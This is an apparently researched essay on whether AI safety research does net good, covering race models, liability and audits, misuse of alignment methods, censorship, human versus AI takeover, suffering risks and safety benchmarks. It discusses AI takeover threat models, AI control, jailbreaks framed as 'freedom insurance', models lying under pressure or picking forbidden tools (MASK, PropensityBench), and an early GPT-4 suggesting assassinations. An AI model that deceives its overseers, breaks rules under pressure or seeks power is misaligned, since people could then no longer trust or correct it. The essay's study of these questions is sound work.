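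Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 20% a year and g is 0.5. Pacing together is then more profitable than racing if the risk from racing is above 10% a year. If safety research cuts that risk from 12% to 8%, racing becomes more profitable, so the firms switch from pacing, which carries no risk, to racing, which carries a risk of 8% a year. But if research speeds up the growth of safety knowledge enough to raise g to 0.8, pacing is more profitable at any risk above 4%.

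So safety research is more likely to encourage restraint if it makes careful development faster or cheaper than if it makes careless development less dangerous. But this calculation compares only what the firms can achieve together, and each may still be tempted to break away. Fudenberg and Koh found that both racing and pacing are stable outcomes at intermediate levels of risk. When risk is low enough, racing remains stable even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

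### Do people really behave this way?

Risk compensation means taking more risk when something becomes safer. A familiar example is a driver who feels protected by a seat belt and drives faster. If people compensate for only a small part of a safety improvement, the improvement still does good. We can use a model to show that a large response is possible, but we need evidence about behaviour to find out how large it is.

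Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but it raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. For someone who always chose it, the chance of that setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

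If players compensated strongly for risk, they should have chosen unsafe development much more often in the 60% group than in the 90% group. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. Players tended to take more risks in the 10% group, but this difference was not statistically significant after the first round. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate test did not predict their choices in the race.

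The opponent's behaviour mattered more. In the researchers' most detailed analysis, players had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, which fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that a capable state losing to a bitter rival may be especially reckless. The evidence for the effect of being behind was weaker, since one version of the analysis found a barely significant effect and another found none. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

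If AI companies behaved like these players, a moderate safety improvement would probably do more good than harm, and reducing competition would matter more than changing the level of risk. But the players bore the whole risk of their choices, whereas the dangerous valley exists because most of the harm falls on other people. The players also could not hold a product back until it was safe. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people race than about when a company decides to release a system.

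### What would the remedies change?

The most direct way to remove the valley is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. If the developer in the worked example were liable for the full 1,000, it would release the system only when the risk was below 1%. Research that cut the risk from 30% to 10% would then do no harm, because the developer would keep waiting. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it is worth only 200, it will release the system at any risk below 5%, leaving a valley between 1% and 5%. Liability also cannot be enforced after an accident that kills everyone.

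Guest and colleagues discuss a related idea, the windfall clause, under which developers share out profits above a very high level. If the developer keeps only 2 of the 10 it earns and still bears 50 of the harm, it releases the system only when the risk is below 4%, instead of 20%. This narrows the valley without relying on the company to pay for a disaster after it happens.

They also suggest licensing. A regulator could block a release until the risk was below 1%, whatever the developer wanted. This works only if the regulator knows the risk and counts all the harm. If it counts the 200 of harm to its own citizens but ignores the 800 that falls on other countries, it will approve the system at any risk below 5%.

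Outside audits help correct the false sense of security. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 0.5%, but an auditor finds that it is 25%. The developer will cancel the release in its own interest, saving society an expected loss of 240. If the auditor finds a risk of 10%, however, the developer will go ahead, because it still profits at any risk below 20%. An audit therefore needs to be combined with liability or licensing to close the valley. Guest and colleagues add that auditors need tests likely to reveal hidden problems, since a dangerous system may appear to behave well.

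As another safeguard, developers can keep a model on their own servers and restrict or withdraw it if something goes wrong. This limits the damage, but it can also encourage them to release riskier systems. If the safeguard cut the loss from an accident in the example from 1,000 to 100, and the developer's share from 50 to 5, the developer would release the system even at a 30% risk. Society would then expect to lose 20, whereas without the safeguard it would have lost nothing.

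In a race, audits may also help by showing each firm what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that when the risk is high, a firm may want to stop only if its rival does. If news of a rival's decision to stop arrives too slowly, both firms may keep going until there is a disaster. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that is unsure whether its rival is rational may wait for the rival to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

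Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose their precautions only once. Real companies can adjust theirs if a rival slows down, so they have more to gain from audits that include unreleased systems.

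## Who gains when an AI does what it is told?

Liability and audits can restrain a developer who wants to avoid a disaster. They do much less to stop a principal who wants to do harm, and a better alignment method gives that principal a better tool. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. One of their examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the system more useful to the government and less likely to harm it by accident, so the government might trust the system with police work that it would never give to an erratic AI.

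The problem doesn't arise when the person who wants to do harm is only a customer. If a company wants its chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, a chatbot that is better aligned with the company will refuse more reliably. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users, and only later trained it to refuse harmful requests. When an outside tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the first version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. That version did what its user wanted, but nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release it.

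Further training can also remove a model's refusals. In 2023, Guest and colleagues wrote that anyone who had a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could make a copy aligned to themselves for hundreds of dollars. They therefore want governments to keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters and to limit the open release of the most powerful models. These measures limit who receives a method without changing the method, which fits Critch's view that an idea's safety depends on who receives it.

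### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply the same worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a future AI better than humans at virtually every kind of thinking. The argument they examine goes like this:

1. An AGI could dominate humanity if it tried.
2. A misaligned AGI probably would try, because power and resources help with almost any goal.
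3. An aligned AGI pursues its principal's goals, so a malicious principal could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Nobody can carry out a long plan with an AGI that doesn't follow their wishes, so this kind of misuse requires alignment.
5. Alignment work therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely and a takeover by people more likely.

Critics of the second premise argue that seizing power takes effort, and that an AI might reach its goal faster by a more specialised route. They add that it might have no overall goal, only habits from its training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a vastly superior AGI could seize power easily while also following the specialised route, and that habits that survived training because they were useful may include seizing power. They claim only that the premise is credible, and they accept that an AI with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight,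 may be less dangerous than one that wants to maximise pleasure without limit.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that the third premise is true by definition, though it can look that way because an aligned AGI does what its operators want. The people whose goals the AGI serves can use it against anyone outside their group, but if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside it. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to run a dictatorship. Another might be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but still liable to turn on everyone.

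They also distinguish static alignment, in which the AGI shares A's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it continues to share A's goals as they change. Static alignment is less useful to a would-be dictator, because the AGI may stop cooperating when his plans change. For the same reason, static alignment can turn into misalignment.

The definition alone therefore doesn't show that alignment work increases misuse. The answer depends on what researchers actually build and who can use it, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the question empirical. They think several current techniques do raise the risk:

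- **Learning from feedback** includes RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a language model gives the feedback by following written principles. Developers use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. The first two qualities make a model a better source of dangerous information. Harmlessness training works against this, but users keep finding ways around it and a little further training can remove it. The inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.
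- **Representation engineering** changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity, for example a pattern associated with honesty. The opposite pattern makes the model more dishonest.
- **Corrigibility** means that people can correct an AI's goals from outside. Anyone who gains control of a corrigible AI can "correct" it to help with a massacre.

Any user can try a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards. Retraining requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has unless the weights are public or stolen. Developers are therefore in the best position to misuse these techniques, and a government can coerce them.

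This analysis shows convincingly how a bad principal could use alignment techniques, but it doesn't measure how much those techniques add to the risk, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative. They also don't estimate what a malicious developer would have had without safety research. Christiano thinks companies would have invented RLHF a little later for commercial reasons. If he is right, a malicious developer would have had it even without safety research.

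They don't want researchers to give up on alignment. They propose worst-case AI safety, which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what an AI does. The main methods they suggest are robustness, which keeps an AI's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and AI control, which tries to keep a system safe even if it is working against its developers. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and thieves, and technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of dual use.

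They give even more weight to social measures, such as slowing races between developers and requiring outsiders to assess risks before release, because these usually reduce both dangers. Openly releasing powerful models is an exception, because it gives more people the means to do harm but stops a few companies from holding all the power.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

A principal doesn't need AGI to misuse alignment. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn their fellow alignment researchers that they are building a "censor's toolkit". Every safeguard suppresses some output, so Ball and Hackemann count a case as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge what was done. They find that a censor can intervene at three stages.

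| Stage | What a censor can do | What it takes | How deep the change goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Remove facts or viewpoints before the model learns them | Very large computing resources and a lot of expertise | Fundamental |
| Training on preferences or written rules | Teach the model to favour a viewpoint or refuse a topic | The model's weights and at least moderate computing resources | Lasting, though others can undo it |
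| Controlling the running model | Add hidden instructions or block answers | Access to the running system, often at little cost | Superficial and easy to change |

Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of their training data, and the Communist Party's newspaper has compiled a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship of the Chinese internet also affects foreign models. Some Western models give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, although their developers may never have intended this.

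At the second stage, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. At the third stage, Financial Times reporters watched a Chinese model called Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

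Private owners do this too. When Grok, his company's chatbot, gave answers Elon Musk disagreed with, he announced that he would "fix" them. Grok later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because somebody had changed its hidden instructions. Some changes also led it to praise Hitler.

These cases show that censors use the same methods as safety teams. It is less clear how much safety research has helped censors, because governments were blocking keywords long before chatbots existed. But a hidden instruction works only on a model that follows instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow them. Grok's praise of Hitler also suggests that clumsy methods give the public some protection, because an owner who wants a subtle bias can't yet rely on getting it without an embarrassing side effect. Better alignment methods would remove this protection.

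Censorship also creates a problem for robustness, one of the candidates that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour. They see no direct path from robustness research to a misuse catastrophe, because the research makes an AI's behaviour more stable without determining what that behaviour is. But jailbreaks can help a student in Beijing find out what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, as well as help a terrorist get instructions for a bomb. Ball and Hackemann report the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Research that stops jailbreaks makes models refuse both requests more reliably, so its value depends partly on what governments and companies have taught their models to refuse.

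Others think the danger is exaggerated. A government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, and in democracies courts and the law protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann reply that this protection works only if the state is able and willing to enforce it. In the United States, the Constitution might even protect an owner who biases his own model.

They still oppose stopping alignment research. They cite suicides that reports have linked to badly aligned chatbots, and point out that criminals would find unguarded models useful. Instead, they call for censorship tests that outsiders can run without a company's cooperation, and for enough competition that users can choose another model. Competition would help an American who dislikes Grok, but it would do little for someone in a country where the government approves every model.

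### Is an AI that nobody controls even worse?

The main reply to the bad principal problem is that an AI nobody can direct may be worse than one directed by a bad person. A dictator wants subjects to rule, while a misaligned AI might have no use for people. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how likely each outcome is and how much harm each would do.

Let t be the probability that a misaligned AGI causes a takeover catastrophe, and T the harm this would do. Let m be the probability that people use an aligned AGI to cause a catastrophe, and M the harm of that. If somebody is going to release the AGI anyway, aligning it reduces the expected harm when

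t × T > m × M.

If t is 50% and m is 10%, alignment is worthwhile unless misuse would be at least five times as bad as an AI takeover. If t is only 10% and m is 30%, alignment does harm unless misuse would be less than a third as bad as a takeover. Someone who expects misaligned AI to be fairly docile and powerful people to be ruthless should therefore reject the reply, even if they think an AI takeover would be much worse than misuse.

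People also disagree about whether a takeover by humans or by AI would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI models for kindness and can watch them far more closely than society watches people. He adds that someone who would seize the world is likely to be worse than the average person, and that people are more likely than AI to act out of sadism or revenge.

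Davidson also gives reasons to think an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. If an AI had seized power, its training would have gone badly wrong, and its values might be stranger than any human's. Future developers may also train AI mostly on automated tasks, which reward getting the job done more than being kind. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

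Even if Davidson is right, his argument is only a weak case against alignment research. With t at 50% and misuse twice as bad as an AI takeover, alignment still reduces expected harm if m is below 25%. The AI he imagines is also fairly kind because developers have trained it to be. He thinks they might give an AI good values but fail to make it obedient. If they stopped trying to do both, an AI takeover could be much worse than the one he describes.

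A bigger weakness of the reply is its assumption that somebody would release the misaligned system. A dictator who would never trust an erratic AI would go without one, but alignment research gives him an obedient AI.

To use invented figures, suppose a reckless company will release its AGI whatever happens, and an alignment method cuts the expected harm from 30 units to 10. Suppose also that a dictator will leave his AGI switched off unless he gets the method, in which case he will use the AGI and do an expected 50 units of harm. Since the method saves 20 units at the company, the research is beneficial only if the chance of the method reaching the dictator is below 40%. So the reply is good where reckless developers are the main danger, and it gets weaker as the method becomes easier for others to copy.

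### Beneficial by whose values?

No experiment can settle the sizes of T and M, because they depend on what makes a future bad. For example, most people would think an AI killing everyone and filling the galaxy with lifeless factories was about the worst thing that could happen. But someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might think a galaxy with billions of people in torment would be worse.

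*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term suffering risks, or s-risks, for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. In the forum post *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked how safety researchers know that their work reduces these risks more than it increases them. Safety work makes human extinction less likely, but some futures without humans would contain very little suffering. Two people could therefore agree on all the effects of a research direction and still disagree about whether Δ(s) is positive or negative. A claim of robust benefit also has to hold for every plausible set of values, unless the person making it says whose values they mean.

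The near-miss worry is that an AI with slightly wrong values could be worse than one with values nothing like ours. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to create minds, but one whose goal is to fill the universe with happy minds might misunderstand happiness and create vast numbers of people with severe depression. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes this case and a more extreme one, in which an AI has a perfect description of human values but a single error reverses the sign, so the AI tries to make everything as bad as possible. With this kind of error, a more accurate description of human values leads to a worse result.

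The essay also gives an everyday example. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign saw a suspicious email and asked the IT staff whether it was real. A staff member replied that it was "a legitimate email", though he later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply let hackers into the campaign chairman's account, so it did more damage than gibberish would have.

Even a tiny chance of such an error might matter to someone who wants to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will otherwise contain one millionth of the suffering that it could. Giving an AI concern for suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed sign would produce all the suffering possible. If the chance of a reversed sign is above one in a million, the attempt does more harm than good in expectation. But this conclusion depends on the first figure, which the author made up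 for illustration. If the future would otherwise contain 1% of the possible suffering, the chance of an error would have to be at least 1% for the attempt to do more harm than good.

On this view, the risk of a near miss is almost zero if nobody does alignment research, rises to a peak as research progresses, and falls to zero if the research succeeds completely. Whether more research helps depends on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows. The essay's author has no firm opinion on whether near misses are the greater danger overall. An AI that wants paperclips might simulate suffering creatures if this helped it make more paperclips, and it would have no reason to spare them the worst agonies, which a nearly aligned AI might avoid causing.

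In the forum discussion, a participant who had declared a conflict of interest compared the problem to darts. The bullseye is a wonderful future, some other parts of the board are horrific, and missing the board scores zero. If we were going to miss the board, slightly better aim could be a disaster. But he expected companies to hit the board without help from safety researchers, because they want their AI to do roughly what they ask. Better aim would then be an improvement.

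MichaelStJules was not convinced that it would, because an AI closer to human values might create many more beings who can suffer, and rivals might threaten those beings to get what they want. The other participant accepted that an AI with the full range of human values would be vulnerable to sign errors and threats in a way that other AIs would not. But he replied that safety research includes finding out whether anyone should build such an AI, and that researchers could aim instead for systems that do limited tasks.

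This is a good answer for a researcher who works on limited systems or on preventing sign errors, but a weaker one for a researcher trying to teach an AI everything people value. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) similarly recommends that some researchers focus on avoiding the worst outcomes. It argues that this is easier than reaching one highly specific outcome and that people with many different values could support it.

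*The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with society's current values could lock in their flaws. Most societies accept factory farming, for instance, and an AI that shared their values could extend it for centuries. The obvious reply is that people should be able to change an AI's goals as their own values improve. This is called dynamic alignment, and it makes moral progress possible. But an AI that follows its principal's changing values will also follow them if they get worse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung associate dynamic alignment with a higher risk of misuse.

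### What if the AI can be harmed?

Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences or interests. If they do, some safety methods may hurt them. AI control can involve watching a system constantly, limiting what it may do, and shutting it down or retraining it when it misbehaves. We would hesitate to treat a person or a dog this way just because they might become dangerous.

For alignment to leave nobody exposed to misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung require group A to contain every being whose interests matter. They note that the broad definitions of alignment favoured by leading companies usually include only humans. If AI systems have interests, an AI that served all of humanity perfectly could still help people mistreat other AIs.

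Even a small chance of harm could matter, because developers can run so many copies of a model. If there is a 1% chance that a restriction slightly hurts each of ten million copies, the expected harm equals 100,000 slight injuries. That harm is real, but small compared with the benefit of even modestly reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill billions of people.

People who favour restrictions can add that most restrictions are temporary. If scientists find good evidence that a system suffers, its developer can loosen the restrictions, whereas nobody could undo a takeover. A defender of AI welfare would answer that developers profit from these systems and will be slow to accept such evidence, as farmers have been with animals. Developers might try to avoid the conflict by training an AI to enjoy obeying, so that restrictions don't frustrate it. But a system trained to say that it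 is content would say so whether or not it was, which would make evidence of suffering harder to find.

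## Can safety be measured apart from capability?

Research has differential benefit if it improves safety more than it improves capabilities. Researchers can test for this by applying a method to a model and then measuring both. This is easier than establishing who will end up using an alignment method or what they will want from it, which no laboratory experiment can show. The optimist in the dispute over interpretability hoped to settle it with such tests.

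Researchers measure safety and capability with separate benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Capability benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning, while safety benchmarks test whether a model lies, repeats stereotypes or helps with crimes. This approach works only if the safety scores measure something other than capability.

### Moving along the trend line or shifting it

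Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain the problem with a graph that plots AI models' safety scores against their capability. More capable models often get better safety scores, so the points cluster around a rising line. A researcher can raise a model's safety score by making it more capable in general, but this only moves the model along the line, to the score expected at its new capability. Improving safety without changing capability moves the model above the line, and only this improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the balance between safety and capabilities.

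Their example is anomaly detection. An AI system that sorts photographs should flag a picture unlike anything in its training data, instead of confidently giving it the wrong label. The usual score is the chance that the system rates a random unusual picture as more anomalous than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%.

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also tend to detect anomalies better. But if this trend continues, a model with perfect ImageNet accuracy would get only about 88% of anomaly-detection comparisons right, so better classifiers alone would not solve the problem. Some methods on the graph improve anomaly detection without making the model much more accurate.

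Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how much a new safety method improves both the safety score and ordinary performance. They also suggest splitting vague aims into parts. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy (having true beliefs), calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty (saying what one believes). Accuracy is a capability, so they would prefer safety researchers to work on the other two.

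### Turning twelve tests into one score

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, looked for such trends in language models across many areas of safety research. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety.

Capability has no natural unit, so the team built one from 12 benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They worked in four steps:

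1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a test from counting more just because its scores are more spread out.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weights for the 12 tests that spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the spread by making all the weights bigger.
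3. They multiplied each model's rescaled scores by the weights and added the results. If bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test, the model's capabilities score is w₁bᵢ₁ + w₂bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂bᵢ₁₂.
4. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The team did this separately for 27 base models, which had learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which had been further trained to follow instructions. The capabilities score accounted for 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results for the base models and 70.8% for the chat models. If the 12 tests were uncorrelated, a single score could account for only about a twelfth (8%) of the variance. For the chat models, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, a single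 score would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variance. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so the single score is a reasonable summary, though it leaves out differences such as unusually strong performance in mathematics.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is easy to calculate by hand. This example has five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, and rank 5 is the best. For each model, d is the difference between its capability rank and its safety rank.

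| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank, benchmark X | d² for X | Safety rank, benchmark Y | d² for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 26 |

For n models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (total of d²)/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. Benchmark X has a correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, so its ranking is nearly the same as the capability ranking. Benchmark Y has a correlation of 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, so the more capable models tend to rank slightly lower on safety.

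Ren and colleagues write these figures as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they report a correlation of 81.5% between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability?

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

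| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
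| Treating people alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations, and a language model judges the answers in a way meant to match human preferences. Scores had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher MT-Bench score, and announce progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues give a real example from BBQ, a test of social bias. Its designers included some questions that contain enough information to settle the answer, as a check on reading comprehension.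 Google DeepMind reported results on these questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models, although the scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

The negative correlations have different causes. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which suggests that making models bigger won't fix sycophancy. A negative correlation was almost inevitable for WMDP, because models score better on it the less they know about dangerous science, and models that know more science in general will know more of the dangerous kind.

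Small choices in scoring can change the result completely, as the team found with calibration. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Another assigns 90% confidence and gets 95% right. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the second scores 0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.05. The second model scores better because it gets more answers right, even though it is slightly miscalibrated.

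Another measure, RMS calibration error, compares the model's confidence with its success rate. It gives the first model a perfect 0 and the second an error of 0.05. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while RMS calibration error had only 20.1%. The Brier score is useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model. But Ren and colleagues doubt researchers will use it only that way once a benchmark becomes popular, so they prefer measures that remove the effect of capability automatically.

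They also think the results discredit reasoning from first principles about which research is safe. One can argue that an AI that resists attacks must be more intelligent because it copes with harder cases, or that resisting attacks is like resisting poison, which doesn't make a person cleverer. The data supported both arguments. An older test built from deliberately misleading questions had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative one.

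### What a correlation across models leaves open

A high correlation does not show that a safety method raises capabilities. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 over a hundred times its size, which suggests that training on human preferences does more than make a model more capable. MT-Bench's 78.7% correlation with capabilities comes from comparing 26 chat models that had all received some training to follow instructions, which hides most of what such training does. Ren and colleagues have a partial answer, because some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models. Even so, the only direct way to measure a method's effect is to test the same model with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

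The correlation could also arise because the same developers do more to improve both capability and safety. Suppose the companies with the most computing power also spend the most on teaching their models to refuse dangerous requests. The more capable models would then be safer, even if refusal training added nothing to capability. A funder would be wrong to reject refusal training because of that correlation.

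The case against reasoning from first principles is weaker for a similar reason. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm", but their evidence comes from benchmarks. Chatbot Arena records which answers people like. Its results provide very little evidence about whether an AI would deceive its developer to gain power, which is what alignment theorists mostly worry about. They acknowledge that if such dangers persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results can't settle the dispute between the optimist and his opponent.

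The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above about 39% or below about −39% roughly one time in twenty. Even this assumes that the models are independent, but eight are different sizes of the same model, Qwen-1.5. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs was 28.5% for chat models but −31.6% for base models. The low correlations justify concluding only that the link with capability is weak.

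A bad benchmark can also appear separate from capability because its scores are mostly noise. If a test's true correlation with capability is 80%, but only a quarter of the variance in its scores reflects real differences between models, the measured correlation falls to about 40%. MACHIAVELLI may have this problem, since its scores hardly differed between models and small errors could change their ranking. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

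A high correlation with capability also does not make an improvement worthless. A medical chatbot that knows more will recommend fewer wrong doses, whether or not improving it counts as safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems have fewer random accidents, but point out that they can also do more harm in the wrong hands. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models bigger will not solve on its own. This is a good reason for safety researchers to leave the chatbot's medical knowledge to other people, but it does not show that improving that knowledge does more harm than good.

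### Newer models

The main analysis covered only models with publicly available weights, and those models are now far behind the best. Even in 2024, GPT-4o, added in an appendix, scored well above all the others. Later studies have tested newer models but measure capability in other ways.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Six of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*, so their results are not independent confirmation. They pressured each model to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that a false claim would make more convincing. Then they asked it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it believed. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted that belief, so an ignorant model could still be honest.

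Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. These results support the view that some safety properties do not automatically improve as models become more capable. They also show that safe behaviour is hard to define, since a model that writes a false press statement on request is dishonest to the public but obeys whoever requested it.

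The MASK paper also notes that larger models at first did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but that still larger models did better. A benchmark that is separate from capability in one generation of models may therefore not stay separate in later ones, and the 88% limit for anomaly detection could also turn out to be wrong.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests what a model does when safe methods fail. The model gets a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool that the rules clearly forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model receives increasingly urgent messages to finish. Since either tool would supposedly complete the task, the model's choice should depend more on its inclinations than on its skill. The correlation between models' safety on this test and their LMArena ratings, which the study used as a measure of capability,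 was only about 0.10. *Safetywashing* had counted the same ratings, under LMArena's earlier name, Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

Safety also varies widely between recent models. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general scaling would predict. The finding about training is closer to the evidence a funder needs, because it concerns the effect of a kind of training and not just differences between finished models.

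### Does a better score mean less danger?

A benchmark can be separate from capability and still be a poor measure of real harm. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers usually measure safety by counting how often a model refuses harmful questions. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless. Some newer tests therefore also reward helpful responses, such as explaining why the model can't do what the user asked.

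A model can also seem safe because it is incompetent. Among base models, which haven't been trained to refuse, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2%, compared with −31.4% for chat models. The weaker base models may have resisted mainly because they couldn't produce a useful answer.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known dangers defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harm. Without that distinction, a model could improve its score by avoiding many mild insults while still occasionally giving fatal advice.

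The score also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how common the requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But self-harm requests made up only 0.05% of the real conversations they studied, compared with 5.93% for sexual content. Multiplying gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 90,000 conversations and one unrefused sexual request per 110, a difference of roughly 800 times. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs. This still doesn't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of answers about sexual content.

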